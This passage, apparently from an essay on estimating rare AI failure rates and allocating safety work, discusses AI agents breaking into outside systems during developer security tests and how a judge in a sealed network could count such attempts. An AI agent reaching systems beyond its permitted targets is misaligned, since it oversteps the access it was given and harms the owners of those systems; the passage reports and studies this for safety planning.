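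The choice of reference distribution explains much of the gap. These estimates mostly cover people's use of a model, while the break-ins happened when developers were testing one. Suppose an agent breaks into an outside system in one of every 10,000 security tests and never in ordinary use. The correct estimate for ordinary use would be zero, but a developer that ran 50,000 security tests should expect about five break-ins. To cover this failure, the developer would have to treat its own tests as uses of the model. It could run them in a sealed copy of the network and have the judge count every attempt to reach something outside the permitted targets.

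Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in response to the break-ins, not because of a forecast. Reacting to an incident can still fit the allocation rule, because one observed failure can change an estimate a great deal. With the prior suggested earlier for rare failures, 10,000 clean runs give a mean estimate of about one in 180,000. If one of those runs had failed, the mean would be about one in 10,000, or about 18 times as high. Security work also protects against many failures at once, including some that nobody has listed.

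The shift also enlarged the budget for protective work, because Anthropic took people from product work. The allocation rule doesn't cover this, since it only divides a fixed budget among failure modes. A forecast might have justified the same move before anyone was harmed, but only if managers had found it credible enough to take 150 people off their products.

Relying on incidents means that someone has to be harmed first, and it favours failures that people notice. A model that breaks into a company's computers will probably attract attention, but one that occasionally gives subtly wrong medical advice could do as much harm without producing an incident report. Estimates would be most valuable for these less noticeable failures, provided that the judge could recognise them.
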